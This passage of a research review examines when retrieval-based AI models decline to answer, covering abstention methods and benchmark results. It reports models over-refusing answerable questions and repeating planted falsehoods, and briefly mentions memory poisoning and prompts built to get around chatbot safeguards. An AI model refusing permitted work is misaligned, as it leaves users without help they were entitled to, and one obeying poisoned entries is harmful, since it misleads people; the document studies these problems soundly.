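Self-rated probabilities share this weakness and are also overconfident. A developer can partly correct for the overconfidence by setting the cut-off according to measured accuracy. If answers rated at 95% are right only 70% of the time, the developer can treat 95% as 70%. But if the model rates every answer at 95%, no cut-off helps, because the score doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

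### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues advise against declining every time the judge of sufficiency finds the context insufficient, because the models they tested correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these questions had only two possible answers. In others, the passages supplied part of what was needed and the model knew the rest, as when the assistant knows that Poland's currency is the złoty.

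They therefore combined the judge's label with the model's confidence, using logistic regression. This is a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × label))

The label is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ come from fitting the formula to past questions whose answers somebody has marked right or wrong. The system answers if the result is above a cut-off.

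For example, suppose the fit gives b = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and the cut-off is 0.7. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.80 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't, so the system gives it only when the context is sufficient. An answer with a confidence of 1, such as the złoty, gets 0.73 even with insufficient context, so the system gives it, whereas a rule based on the label alone would have declined.

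Joren and colleagues found that, at equal coverage, the combination raised selective accuracy by up to 2–10% over confidence alone for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two Wikipedia articles. It came at cut-offs strict enough to give the highest accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% on the same questions at about 70% coverage. Gemma did not improve on Musique, a harder set whose questions require up to four facts. It answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and the label's fitted weight was zero.

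The method works with models that a developer can reach only through an API, and changing the cut-off requires no retraining. But it requires marked answers from the system's own use, and a fit made on one set of questions may not suit another.

The study's findings about particular models are out of date, since it tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 27B. It found that passages made models less willing to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages but only 18.6% with them. Later work fits this pattern. In the Minecraft test, for example, models that could search again declined less often on questions they couldn't answer. Later work also showed a gap in the idea of sufficiency. Setiawan separates missing evidence from misleading evidence and points out that detecting misleading evidence requires checking whether the passage is correct.

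### Checking the drafted answer

A system can also have the model write a draft and then test whether the passages support it. The checker splits the draft into separate claims and compares each with the passages. It is often a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If a claim lacks support, the system can delete it, search again or decline. This method requires one comparison for each pair of claim and passage, and users must wait for the check before they see any text.

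The check can catch an invented figure or a claim that came from the model's memory, so it is the natural way to enforce a rule that every answer must come from the documents. However, it can reject good answers. Joren and colleagues gave an NLI model the known right answer and used it to judge whether the context was sufficient. When the model found support, the context was sufficient 94% of the time, but the model missed 27% of the sufficient contexts.

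NLI models can also label a text as supported because it shares words with the source. *Signed but Steerable* used an NLI model to screen updates to a store for silently changed facts. The model classified a near-copy with an altered fact as entailed by the original text, and the screen's AUROC was 0.18, far worse than chance. That test covered new entries, but the same error can occur with a drafted answer such as "Staff may book a room in Berlin up to £120 a night", which repeats nearly every word of the UK passage.

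Nor can this check tell whether the passage is true, so it would pass a draft that repeats the £180 note.

### Answers with and without the passages

If the model's training covered the subject, the system can check the answer from the retrieved passages against the model's own answer from memory. In the simplest version that Setiawan tested, the model answers once with the passages and once from memory. If it has no confident answer from memory, the system keeps the answer from the passages. If it has a confident answer and the two disagree, the system declines.

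This catches some false passages, but it also discards many correct answers, because the model's memory is often the source that is wrong. A second version declines only if an NLI model finds that a passage contradicts the answer from memory, and it loses fewer correct answers. Both versions fail when the memory and the passage contain the same error.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, built a system called SABER that does not treat disagreement as the test. It estimates separately whether each of the two answers is right. The procedure has four steps:

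1. The model reads the question alone, and SABER records its hidden state, the numbers inside the model at a chosen layer.
2. The model writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the passages.
3. The model rereads each chain to judge whether it is likely to be correct, and SABER records and averages the hidden states again.
4. Two small predictors turn these numbers into two probabilities, one for each answer.

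If only one probability reaches 0.5, SABER gives that answer. If both do, it gives the likelier one, and if neither does, it declines.

Zhu and colleagues compared SABER with prompts that offered "I don't know" as an option. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best prompt answered 60% of questions and got 29% of those wrong, while SABER answered 65% and got 16% of those wrong. Each prompt produced a single point on the risk-coverage plot. SABER produced a curve that lay below those points for all four models tested, meaning it had a lower error rate when answering the same share of questions.

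The comparison favours SABER somewhat, because its predictors were trained on questions from the same five datasets as the test, whereas the prompts used no training. SABER also needs about 13 passes through the model for each question, thousands of questions with marked answers, and access to hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API do not normally provide.

Comparing the two answers would add little for the staff assistant, because no model's memory contains the company's hotel limits. The approach suits questions about public facts, where both sources have a fair chance of being right.

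### Training a model to decline

Training can build the decision into the model, so that it takes no extra computation when someone asks a question. The simplest way is to include training examples where the right response is "I don't know". Joren and colleagues did this with 2,000 questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient context. Llama 3.1 8B then declined less often, falling from 54% of Musique questions before training to 39% after, and its wrong answers rose from 27% to 36%. Training on right answers alone had lowered the share it declined further, to 31%, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but the other 80% of the examples had trained the model to answer.

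GRACE, the system by Zhao and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The first step is choosing the examples. Zhao and colleagues ran five search methods on each question and split the results into halves. They made sure the supporting passage was present in one half and replaced it with a distracting passage in the other. If answerable questions had come with only the right passages and unanswerable ones with random passages, the model could have learned to decline whenever the passages were off topic, and it would then fail on the Berlin question.

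The second part is the reward, which a program computes in stages:

- A response in the wrong format earns 0, and the scoring stops.
- The right format earns 0.5.
- A correct decision about whether the evidence is sufficient earns 1 more. A wrong decision stops the scoring at 0.5.
- If the evidence is sufficient and the model recognises this, it earns a further amount for how closely its quoted evidence and its answer match the reference.

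A lucky guess therefore earns nothing beyond the 0.5 for format, which removes the incentive to guess that ordinary accuracy scoring creates.

The model writes eight responses to each question. Training scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the evidence is missing, and two responses report this while six give an answer. The two correct responses each get a reward of 1.5 and the other six get 0.5, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct responses score (1.5 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and become more likely. The other six score about −0.6 and become less likely.

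Zhao and colleagues tested GRACE on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Another language model graded the responses.

| Model and test | Answerable questions answered correctly, before and after | Missing evidence recognised, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 79% → 74% | 42% → 75% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 90% → 92% | 61% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 71% → 70% | 31% → 75% |
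| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27% → 89% | 89% → 45% |

Training made the models much better at declining on QASPER and made Qwen slightly better at it on HotpotQA. In the last row, the untrained Llama declined far too often. Training made it answer more, but it then failed to decline in more than half of the cases where the evidence was absent. Overall accuracy rose in all four rows, but in the last row it rose because the model declined less.

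The skill also transferred poorly. Qwen trained on QASPER and tested on HotpotQA recognised missing evidence 59% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained model. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

Training GRACE takes only about 32 hours of GPU time and some 2,000 questions. However, each question needs an answer, and somebody must mark the exact sentences that support it. A developer must also retrain GRACE to change the balance between answering and declining, whereas with selective generation they can just move a cut-off.

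When the model finds the evidence insufficient, GRACE counts a warning as successful abstention, even though the model may also offer a best guess from memory. The study of questions about images, by contrast, counted a hedged answer as an attempt to answer.

### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

Someone has to choose the cut-off for any of these scores. Conformal methods choose it from labelled examples and guarantee an upper limit on a particular kind of error. Suppose the company wants the assistant to let through at most 10% of the questions that it would answer wrongly. The procedure is as follows:

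1. Collect past questions that the assistant would answer wrongly, say 99 of them.
2. Compute the score of each and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 90th score as the cut-off.
4. Answer a new question only if its score is higher than that.

For n examples and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

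The guarantee follows from counting. If a new question that the assistant would get wrong comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among them. It exceeds the cut-off only if it falls in one of the top ten places, so the chance is at most 10%. This holds however the score is calculated. Even a score unrelated to whether the answer is right would satisfy the guarantee, but it would also block about 90% of the right answers.

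The guarantee limits how many of the questions that the assistant would get wrong pass the cut-off, to 10%. It does not limit the share of given answers that are wrong. Suppose the assistant would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 30 of these pass. If 600 right answers also pass, 4.8% of the given answers are wrong. If a poor score lets through only 70 right answers, 30% are wrong, and the guarantee still holds. The 10% is also an average over all questions, so the assistant could let through 2% of its errors about mileage and 40% of its errors about foreign travel.

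A company can test its system's answers directly by setting a cut-off, taking a fresh sample of answers that pass it, and having someone check them. If all 29 answers in the sample are right, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate among passing answers is below 10%. If the true error rate were 10% or more, the chance of 29 right answers in a row would be at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

Both guarantees assume that future questions resemble past ones. They fail if the company opens a Berlin office and employees start asking about German tax. They also fail if the store changes, even if the questions stay the same. A question about Berlin might have scored below the cut-off before the £180 note was saved, but it scores far above it afterwards. An assistant that saves notes every day keeps changing the store that the company used to set its cut-off. Memory poisoning is worse, because an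 attacker can write an entry specifically to score well.

The company can restore the guarantee by labelling new examples and repeating the procedure, but it first has to notice that something has changed. Conformal methods therefore suit a fixed set of documents better than a memory. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) lists them among the techniques that researchers have applied to programs that turn questions into database queries. A database's structure usually changes less often than a collection of notes, though its users' questions can still change over time.

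### Declining without a score

Wu uses the term "statistical abstention" for all methods that produce an answer and then estimate whether to trust it. In the alternative, "structural abstention", the system can express only questions it can answer. It declines because a question has no match, so it needs no confidence estimate.

Wu led the development of such a system at Apple, where it ran for about two years. Sales staff asked about figures such as sales and stock, and the answers came from a database. A language model helped to conduct the conversation, but it never produced a figure. The steps were:

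1. The system picks out the terms in the question, such as a product, a city and a date, and matches names of shops against an official register.
2. It looks for a question template that fits these terms. People who knew the database had written a few thousand templates, each specifying which table to use and how to add up the numbers.
3. If a template fits, the system restates the question in plain words and asks the user to confirm it.
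4. A fixed program turns the confirmed question into a database query and runs it.
5. If no template fits, the system asks for missing details or suggests similar questions that it can answer.

Recognizing the terms in a question is therefore not enough, because the whole question must fit a template. Wu gives the example of a request for sales at "premium-tier" and "standard authorized" stores in one city. The database contains both terms, but some stores belong to both groups, so adding the two totals would count those stores' sales twice. The system asks the user to choose one group. A model writing its own query would probably return a total that the user had no reason to doubt.

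The system declines every question that nobody anticipated, and somebody has to write each new template. The confirmation also adds a turn for users. Wu recommends the design only where users cannot check the answer themselves, where they ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly, and where a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. An analyst investigating an anomaly in data she knows well meets none of these conditions, because she can read the query herself, her questions are new each time, and a refusal only slows her down.

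The system can still give wrong answers, because a template with a mistake in it gives a wrong figure every time and users may confirm a question without reading it carefully. Wu publishes no accuracy figures for the system and acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim that users are better off with visible refusals than with fluent errors. At the end of the period he describes, the company was already moving to a more flexible design in which a language model writes the query but the database still does the arithmetic.

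This approach would suit part of the staff assistant's work. Hotel limits could be kept in a table that has one row per country and that only the finance team can edit. If someone asked about Berlin, the assistant would look for Germany's row, find none, and reply that no limit is on record. The £180 note saved from a chat could not affect the answer, because it is not in the table. There is no such table for questions about how to interpret the leave policy, so the assistant would still need one of the statistical methods for those.

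## How often do current systems decline when they should?

How often current systems decline when they should depends mainly on what is wrong with the evidence. In tests from 2025 and 2026, many models detected when the retrieved passages did not contain an answer, though a few almost never did. Small models did much worse when a passage contained a false answer, and no larger models were tested on this. Some of the models that declined most reliably also declined many questions they had the evidence to answer.

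### Missing evidence

The most detailed test of missing evidence is the Minecraft study by Thakur and colleagues. It includes 700 questions that the old copy of the wiki could answer, as well as the 300 that it could not. For every question in both sets, a language model wrote a short scene based on the old pages, such as a player riding a horse across the plains towards a fence gate, and then added a question about one fact.

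The scenes make the test harder because they lead the search to the passages they came from. For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one such passage, which was on topic but lacked the fact needed to answer. When the researchers removed the scenes, the average rate of correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Tests that use bare questions may therefore overstate how well systems handle the longer messages people send.

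Thakur and colleagues tested 40 configurations of 27 models, running 13 of the models both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before replying. They tested each configuration with no retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with up to two further searches when the model judged its passages insufficient. A reply counted as a correct abstention only if it stated that the model lacked the answer, without denying the premise or guessing.

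| Setup | Unanswerable: admitted not knowing | Unanswerable: denied the premise | Unanswerable: gave an answer | Answerable: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 32.4% | about 50% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | about 30% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | about 36% | 69.3% |

A single search more than tripled correct abstention. Models also attempted more of the answerable questions (97.3%, compared with 90.6% without retrieval), so the increase did not come from greater caution in general. The retrieved passages probably make it clearer which information is missing. For example, Llama 3.3 70B made up a figure for copper horse armor without passages but abstained when it was given some.

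With one search, correct abstention ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. Gemini's rate was high partly because it declined often, attempting only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B had the best balance, with 83.3% correct abstention while attempting 95.7% of the answerable questions.

Gemma's result needs some caution because an unanswerable question entered the test only if Gemma 4 31B had already classified the retrieved passages as not answering it. This may have removed questions that the model would have wrongly tried to answer. A smaller Gemma model also labelled the replies as abstentions, denials or answers. Its labels matched the majority label from three people on 96% of a sample of 70 replies, so the labelling is probably sound overall.

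### Why more searching can hurt

Letting models search again significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 configurations and significantly raised it in none. In one case, Thakur and colleagues asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature the old wiki did not cover. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after one search, but after searching further, it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that.

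Extra text seems to explain part of the drop. When 11 models ran a single search that returned ten passages instead of five, correct abstention fell from 56.8% to 51.7%. It fell to 44.9% when the models could search repeatedly. The rest of the drop is harder to explain, because repeated searching also changes the queries and makes the model assess its own evidence. In that assessment, the model is asked to judge whether the passages are enough to answer, but not whether it should answer at all.

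Better search had a similar, smaller effect. When Thakur and colleagues added query rewriting and re-ranking, average correct abstention across 12 models fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. All 12 models moved in the same direction, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant. Plain keyword search had the lowest accuracy and the highest rate of correct abstention, 59.4%. When a store lacks the answer, a better search may find the passage that most resembles an answer.

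This complicates the advice to search again before declining. Suppose a wrong reply loses 4 points, a right one earns 1, and a premise denial counts as wrong. Among 100 answerable questions, the further searches added 0.8 right answers and removed about 0.2 wrong ones, which gained 1.6 points. Among 100 unanswerable questions, they added 10 bad replies, which lost 40 points. On these figures, searching again raises the total score only if fewer than about 4% of users' questions are unanswerable. A company could still benefit from a second search by adding a separate check of the evidence after it, but this study did not test that design.

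### False evidence

Setiawan tested the same questions with good, missing and false evidence, so any change in how often a model declined came from the passages. He took 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and 500 from HotpotQA. To create false evidence, a program replaced the right answer in a passage with something of the same type. In a passage about a song, for example, it changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The model received the altered passage along with four others that did not contain the answer. The program could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

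The three models were Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. With a prompt telling them to abstain if the passages were insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the time when the answer was missing, but 41.6% of the time when one passage was false. Of the answers they gave in the false-passage case, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were right.

| Method | Answered when a passage was false | Answered when the passages were good |
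| --- | --- | --- |
| Told to use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also told to abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also told to reason step by step first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Declines if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Declines if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

A false passage still contains an answer, so neither telling a model to abstain nor having it reason longer about sufficiency will reveal that the name is wrong. Checking passages against the models' memories caught many of the errors, but those memories were unreliable, since the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. Most of the conflicts in the fourth row were therefore probably between a false passage and a false memory, so the check caught those errors by luck. The conflict check cut answers from false evidence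 by about two thirds, but it also cut answers from good evidence by more than half. It discarded half of the answers that a model had gotten right from good passages. The version in the last row, which uses an NLI model, discarded 31%, so it was better at distinguishing false evidence from good.

Results also depended on the kind of question. Under the plain instruction to abstain, the models answered from false evidence on about 63% of the Natural Questions items but only about 20% of the HotpotQA items. Setiawan suggests that a changed name in HotpotQA often breaks the link between two facts, which a model can notice without knowing the truth. The error in the false £180 note about Berlin is probably harder to notice, because the note gives one figure for one city and links to nothing else.

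The 41.6% comes from three small models, compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, so it can't be taken as a general rate for current systems. Larger models have not been tested in this setup. Setiawan checked 200 of the altered passages and found 26 broken, for example because the new name was the wrong kind of thing. These flaws may have made the falsehoods easier to spot. The models also declined about a fifth of questions even with good evidence, so some of their abstentions on false evidence were probably due to general caution.

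### Ambiguous, contradictory and otherwise flawed evidence

RefusalBench covers all six kinds of defect that Muhamed and colleagues defined. Their single-document test has 1,600 items and their multi-document test has 1,506, but each was built from only 100 original questions. For example, one original question was when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version replaces the name with "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so the question could refer to either company.

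With one document, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score for declining, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, at 47.4%. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also chose the right reason from a list of six, so the models may have declined some of the remaining questions too.

| Defect | One document: answered anyway | One document: declined for the right reason | Several documents: answered anyway | Several documents: declined for the right reason |
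| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 44% | 42% |
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |
| False premise | 4% | 53% | 12% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 8% | 53% | 3% |
| Opinion or prediction | 10% | 50% | 33% | 26% |

With one document, ambiguity was the only defect that models often missed altogether. When the evidence had the wrong level of detail, they declined 94% of the time but nearly always gave missing information as the reason. A user may still learn enough from that reply, but the wrong reason does more harm when two policies conflict, because an employee told that information is missing will look for a third document instead of reporting the conflict.

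Models did worse with several documents, answering more than half of the questions whose key information was absent and 44% of those whose sources contradicted each other. Real knowledge stores usually supply several passages at once, so the multi-document results are more relevant to a staff assistant.

The models also declined many questions that had only a mild defect. In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to decline 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it declined over 60% of those it should have answered. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones. Asking for a confidence rating would not have helped much, because the models gave the maximum rating to more than 73% of their replies, while only 40–69% of replies were right.

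Language models wrote the altered questions, and four models had to approve each one. The four included the two top scorers, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. A human expert checked 180 items from each test and accepted 93% of the single-document items and 88% of the multi-document ones. Some of the apparent failures on the multi-document test may therefore be due to faulty questions.

### Reasoning, size and release date

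Models that reason at length answer many questions more accurately, but they can be worse at declining to answer when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which these models are explicitly trained on.

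Thakur and colleagues tested the same 13 models with thinking on and off to isolate the effect of reasoning. Without retrieval, thinking lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. The drop was significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. Over 3,404 pairs of replies, thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and 51 denials into abstentions. Slightly more than half of the lost abstentions became denials, and the rest became attempted answers.

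Qwen3's reply about copper horse armor suggests one explanation, though the study doesn't establish the cause. A model that reasons at length can go through every kind of armor it recalls, find no copper, and take that as proof that copper armor does not exist. A model that replies at once has less opportunity to reason this way.

With one search, however, thinking made almost no difference to correct abstention on average, because it helped some models and harmed others. Correct abstention rose by 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount for the other seven. Qwen3 8B went from 35.0% to 63.4%, while Gemma 4 31B went from 83.3% to 65.0%. In RefusalBench, which also supplies documents, Muhamed and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for thinking changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point. A company that runs a model over its own documents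 cannot tell from these averages whether to turn thinking on, so it has to test both settings.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. This bears on the dispute over whether models lack the ability to recognise unanswerable questions or only the incentive to decline them. If the finding holds for questions about documents, models already have at least part of the ability, and training that rewards abstention could build on it.

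Model size seems to matter less for abstention than for accuracy. Among the 20 open-weight models that Thakur and colleagues tested with one search, size had a rank correlation of 0.60 with accuracy (on a scale from −1 to 1) and −0.24 with correct abstention. The second correlation is not significant, but with 20 models a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that larger models were little better at abstaining.

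Muhamed and colleagues also conclude that increasing model size does not help, but their figures are mixed. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and rose from 5% to 19% across the OLMo 2 family. Only the Qwen 1.5 family stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5B to 72B.

Thakur and colleagues also found no significant link between release month and how well their 27 models abstained, partly because recent families such as Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next often deny the premise instead of abstaining. Both this finding and the one on thinking changed when the researchers counted denials as abstentions. They tested no Claude model and only the smaller commercial models from OpenAI and Google, so the result does not extend to those companies' largest systems.

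### Declining too often

*LIT-RAGBench* directly measures over-abstention, using questions about invented companies and products that no model could know from training. People wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese, with some help from GPT-5. They removed the supporting passages to make 54 unanswerable versions, and added six more in which the evidence was contradictory or cut off. GPT-5 translated the set into English.

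| Model | Declined correctly, Japanese / English | Declined answerable questions, Japanese / English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% / 96.7% | 14.8% / 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% / 93.3% | 3.7% / 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 88.3% | 0.0% / 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% / 86.7% | 3.7% / 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% / 83.3% | 20.4% / 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined the most questions, but only three more than GPT-5 in Japanese and two more in English. It also declined 6 more answerable questions than GPT-5 in Japanese and 15 more in English. GPT-5 therefore did better overall, unless a wrong answer is many times worse than an unnecessary refusal. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than GPT-5 on both counts, which shows that a model can decline too many answerable questions and still answer too many that it should decline.

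Some of the unnecessary refusals came from how the documents were split and ordered. When the researchers split a large table across several passages, repeated the header in each, and shuffled them, nearly all models failed to extract the data, and many abstained although every row was present. An assistant that looks up hotel limits in a long table could fail in the same way, and keeping the table whole may help more than changing the model.

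The study has 54 answerable questions, so each one changes a rate by almost two percentage points. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and the study does not report whether its grades were checked against human grades. The large gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in English is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the smaller gaps between models could be.

Developers can also train a model to decline, with mixed results. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The training raised correct abstention in the Minecraft test from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B and two similar models lost so many good answers that they did no better overall than the best similarly cautious models without such training.

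### Commercial products

A finished product combines search, prompts and a model, so results for the model alone may not apply to it. In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues compared three complete products. They ran each product three times on 1,000 questions, 18 of which could not be answered from the documents, so each product had 54 chances to decline correctly.

| Product and model | Questions declined | Right when it answered | Unsupported questions answered | Average score with a 4-point penalty |
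| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 | 0.86 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 | 0.79 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 | 0.77 |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly in how often they declined. Google's product would rank first on ordinary accuracy because it answered nearly everything, but OpenAI's ranked first with the penalty. OpenAI's would still rank first if correct answers to the 18 unsupported questions earned credit.

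A product that declined often was not necessarily good at recognising questions its documents could not answer. CustomGPT.ai's product declined about 330 times, but the documents could answer 289 of those questions. In 258 of the 289 cases, its search had returned no sources, so declining was reasonable and the remedy is a better search. OpenAI's product did about as well on the questions the documents could not answer, and it declined fewer than 60 of the answerable ones.

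Excluding the 18 unsupported questions, 98% of the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources, and Google's product had retrieved passages for all of its wrong answers. Allowing a system to answer only when its search returns something would have prevented almost none of these errors.

CustomGPT.ai employees wrote the paper, which names no outside funder. They disclose the conflict of interest and have released the answers and grades for others to check, and their own product came last on their main measure. OpenAI's and Google's products received an explicit instruction to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept one. Its product still declined most often, so the comparison describes the products as configured and provides little evidence about the models behind them.

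Eighteen unsupported questions are too few to distinguish OpenAI's product from CustomGPT.ai's on this measure, but enough to distinguish both from Google's. All the questions were about public facts, so the study does not show how the products behave with private documents.

### Memories of past conversations

None of these studies tested a memory that a system had written from its own conversations. LongMemEval, a benchmark built on long chat histories, includes questions about things the user never said, the closest equivalent to unanswerable questions about documents. Without results on those questions, it is unclear whether the rates above apply to memory.

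A document store has a known list of contents, but a memory holds only what was selected for saving, so a missing record doesn't show that the user never mentioned something. If an employee asks which hotel in Leeds she said she preferred and the assistant finds no record, replying "You never told me" denies the premise of her question. She may have told the assistant in a conversation from which it saved nothing, or a later summary may have dropped the detail. The justified reply is that the assistant has no record of her preference.

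### Where the findings agree

The most consistent finding across the studies is that relevant but insufficient passages can lead systems to answer when they should decline. Thakur and colleagues found that models declined less often as searches returned more text, Muhamed and colleagues found far more missed refusals with several documents than with one, and nearly all the products' wrong answers drew on sources. The tests used different questions and scoring methods, so a flaw shared by the tests is unlikely to explain the pattern.

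The studies disagree about how well models handle missing evidence. Setiawan's three small models declined at least 99% of the time, the models in *LIT-RAGBench* mostly 75–95% of the time, and those in the Minecraft test only 56%. Much of the gap probably comes from the instructions, because Setiawan and *LIT-RAGBench* told models to answer from the passages, while the Minecraft test also let them use their own knowledge, which leaves more room for guessing and premise denial. A company that wants reliable abstention on private documents should start with the stricter instruction and then measure how many good answers it loses.

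The finding on false evidence has the narrowest range of tests behind it, with three small models and altered passages from one program. Its scoring is the most transparent, because each model had to mark its reply as an answer or an abstention and a program could count the marks. The other results depend more on automatic judges. In the product comparison, three models from different companies graded the answers and all three agreed on 98.9% of them, but people might still have graded them differently.

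Most of the unanswerable questions were also artificial. Language models wrote those in the Minecraft test and RefusalBench, and *LIT-RAGBench* produced nearly all of its own by deleting passages. The test designers also chose the share of unanswerable questions, which was 30% in the Minecraft test and over half in *LIT-RAGBench*. A company needs its own figure for that share, because the same model can be worth using if 2% of employees' questions have no answer in the store and do more harm than good if 30% have none.

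## What happens to people when a system declines, or should have?

Benchmarks and audits of deployed products record a system's replies, but not what people do after reading them, such as booking a hotel, treating a patient or looking elsewhere. A few experiments have measured people's decisions. In one, participants judged photographs more accurately when they learned that an AI had declined to judge the same photographs. In another, clinicians who learned that an AI had declined to give a prediction missed more needed treatments than they had without AI.

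### News chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in circulation. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard picks ten false claims and writes three prompts for each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts then label each reply as a debunk, misinformation or a non-response. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* defines a non-response as a reply that fails to refute the claim and instead gives an excuse, such as the chatbot lacking the context to judge.

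NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots' non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a structural tradeoff. Chatbots that used to decline had begun to search the web and answer from unreliable sites.

The share of debunks in the same figures also improved, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's monthly reports give a "fail rate" that counts non-responses as failures, and that rate fell from 49% to 35%. The press release from NewsGuard (2025) uses the same term for false claims alone, so its rate almost doubles. Per 100 replies, the chatbots gave 31 fewer non-responses, 14 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Whether users were better off depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a non-response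 0, users gained only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 14/17, or about 0.8 points, which is very low for a false claim about a war or an election.

However, the result depends heavily on which month is used for the comparison.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% |
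| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The June figures come from NewsGuard's report for that month and the July figures from its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*. Between July and August 2025, false answers rose by 15 points while non-responses fell by only 5, so the drop in non-responses cannot explain most of the rise. Between August 2024 and July 2025, non-responses fell by 26 points and false answers rose by only 2. NewsGuard uses ten new claims each month, so one hard set can change the average a lot. The two August audits covered ten chatbots, while the June and July audits covered eleven.

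According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 14 of 30 replies (47%) a year later. Perplexity had not refused any prompts in 2024, so its worse result must have a cause other than fewer refusals, such as harder claims or worse search results.

NewsGuard's non-responses may also combine declining for lack of evidence with safety refusals of malicious prompts, which more evidence would not change. So although the audits clearly show that chatbots declined less, they are weak evidence that this made them spread more falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that answering more prompts and searching the web also made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

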